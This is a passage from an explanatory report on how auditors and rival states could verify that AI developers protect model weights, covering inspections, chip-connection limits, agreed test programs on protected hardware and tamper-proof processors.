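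The auditor's full report can go to the company's board and, where necessary, to a regulator, while the public gets a shorter version. The short version should state which systems the auditor examined, how much access the company allowed and what the auditor had to assume. Otherwise readers may mistake a few weeks' work on one product for approval of the whole company.

### Checks between states

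Two governments might also want proof that each other's developers guard their weights. If they had agreed to restrict the most dangerous models, for example, a third party could steal such a model and use it without being bound by the agreement. But each government is among those most likely to steal the other's weights, and a foreign inspector who learned enough to confirm that the defences were good might also learn how to defeat them.

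The most detailed proposals concern agreements on AI development in general, such as a limit on the size of training runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Foreign inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, set up cameras and interview staff without waiting for a new kind of chip.

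One of their proposals would suit weight security particularly well. It allows a group of chips, perhaps 128, to exchange data quickly with one another but very slowly with anything outside. The outside connection can carry a model's text answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. The proposal was meant to reveal or prevent forbidden training, but the same restriction would slow the theft of weights. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing the model or its code, but they would have to keep monitoring them.

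When a check does involve the model, both sides could agree on a test program and examine its code in advance. Protected hardware would then run the program on the secret model and release only the agreed result. The program could be allowed to ask the model questions but not to read individual weights. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of these techniques in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. A pilot between a friendly government and a willing company is much easier than a test between rivals, who might suspect each other of tampering with the chips.

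*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device for use between rivals. The device adds a second processor to an AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check how the chip is used and enforce agreed rules. A group of states could share the power to change those rules, so that no state could change them alone. According to the paper, early versions may be less secure and support only simple rules.

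| Method | Stage of development | Main difficulty between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | States may intimidate or coach witnesses |
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Usable now, with permission | Inspectors may learn about the defences |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Existing technology with small changes | Inspectors must keep watching the connections |
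| Confidential computing | On sale | May not withstand attacks by a state |
| Agreed test programs on protected hardware | Some techniques piloted | Both sides must trust the hardware |
| Added processors in tamper-proof enclosures | Research | Early versions may be insecure |
| Tamper-resistant devices for weights | Research | No finished device to inspect |
| AAL-4 audits | Research | Auditors need very broad access |

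Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version of the added processor could be designed and tested in less than two years, then fitted to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research. Their view that inspections could be a substitute also depends on governments agreeing to admit foreign inspectors, and a government is likely to be most reluctant to let them into the sites that store its best weights.

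Even a perfect inspection of one data centre can't prove that no copy of the weights exists elsewhere, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors therefore can't detect a copy the way nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium, by comparing a country's stock with its records.
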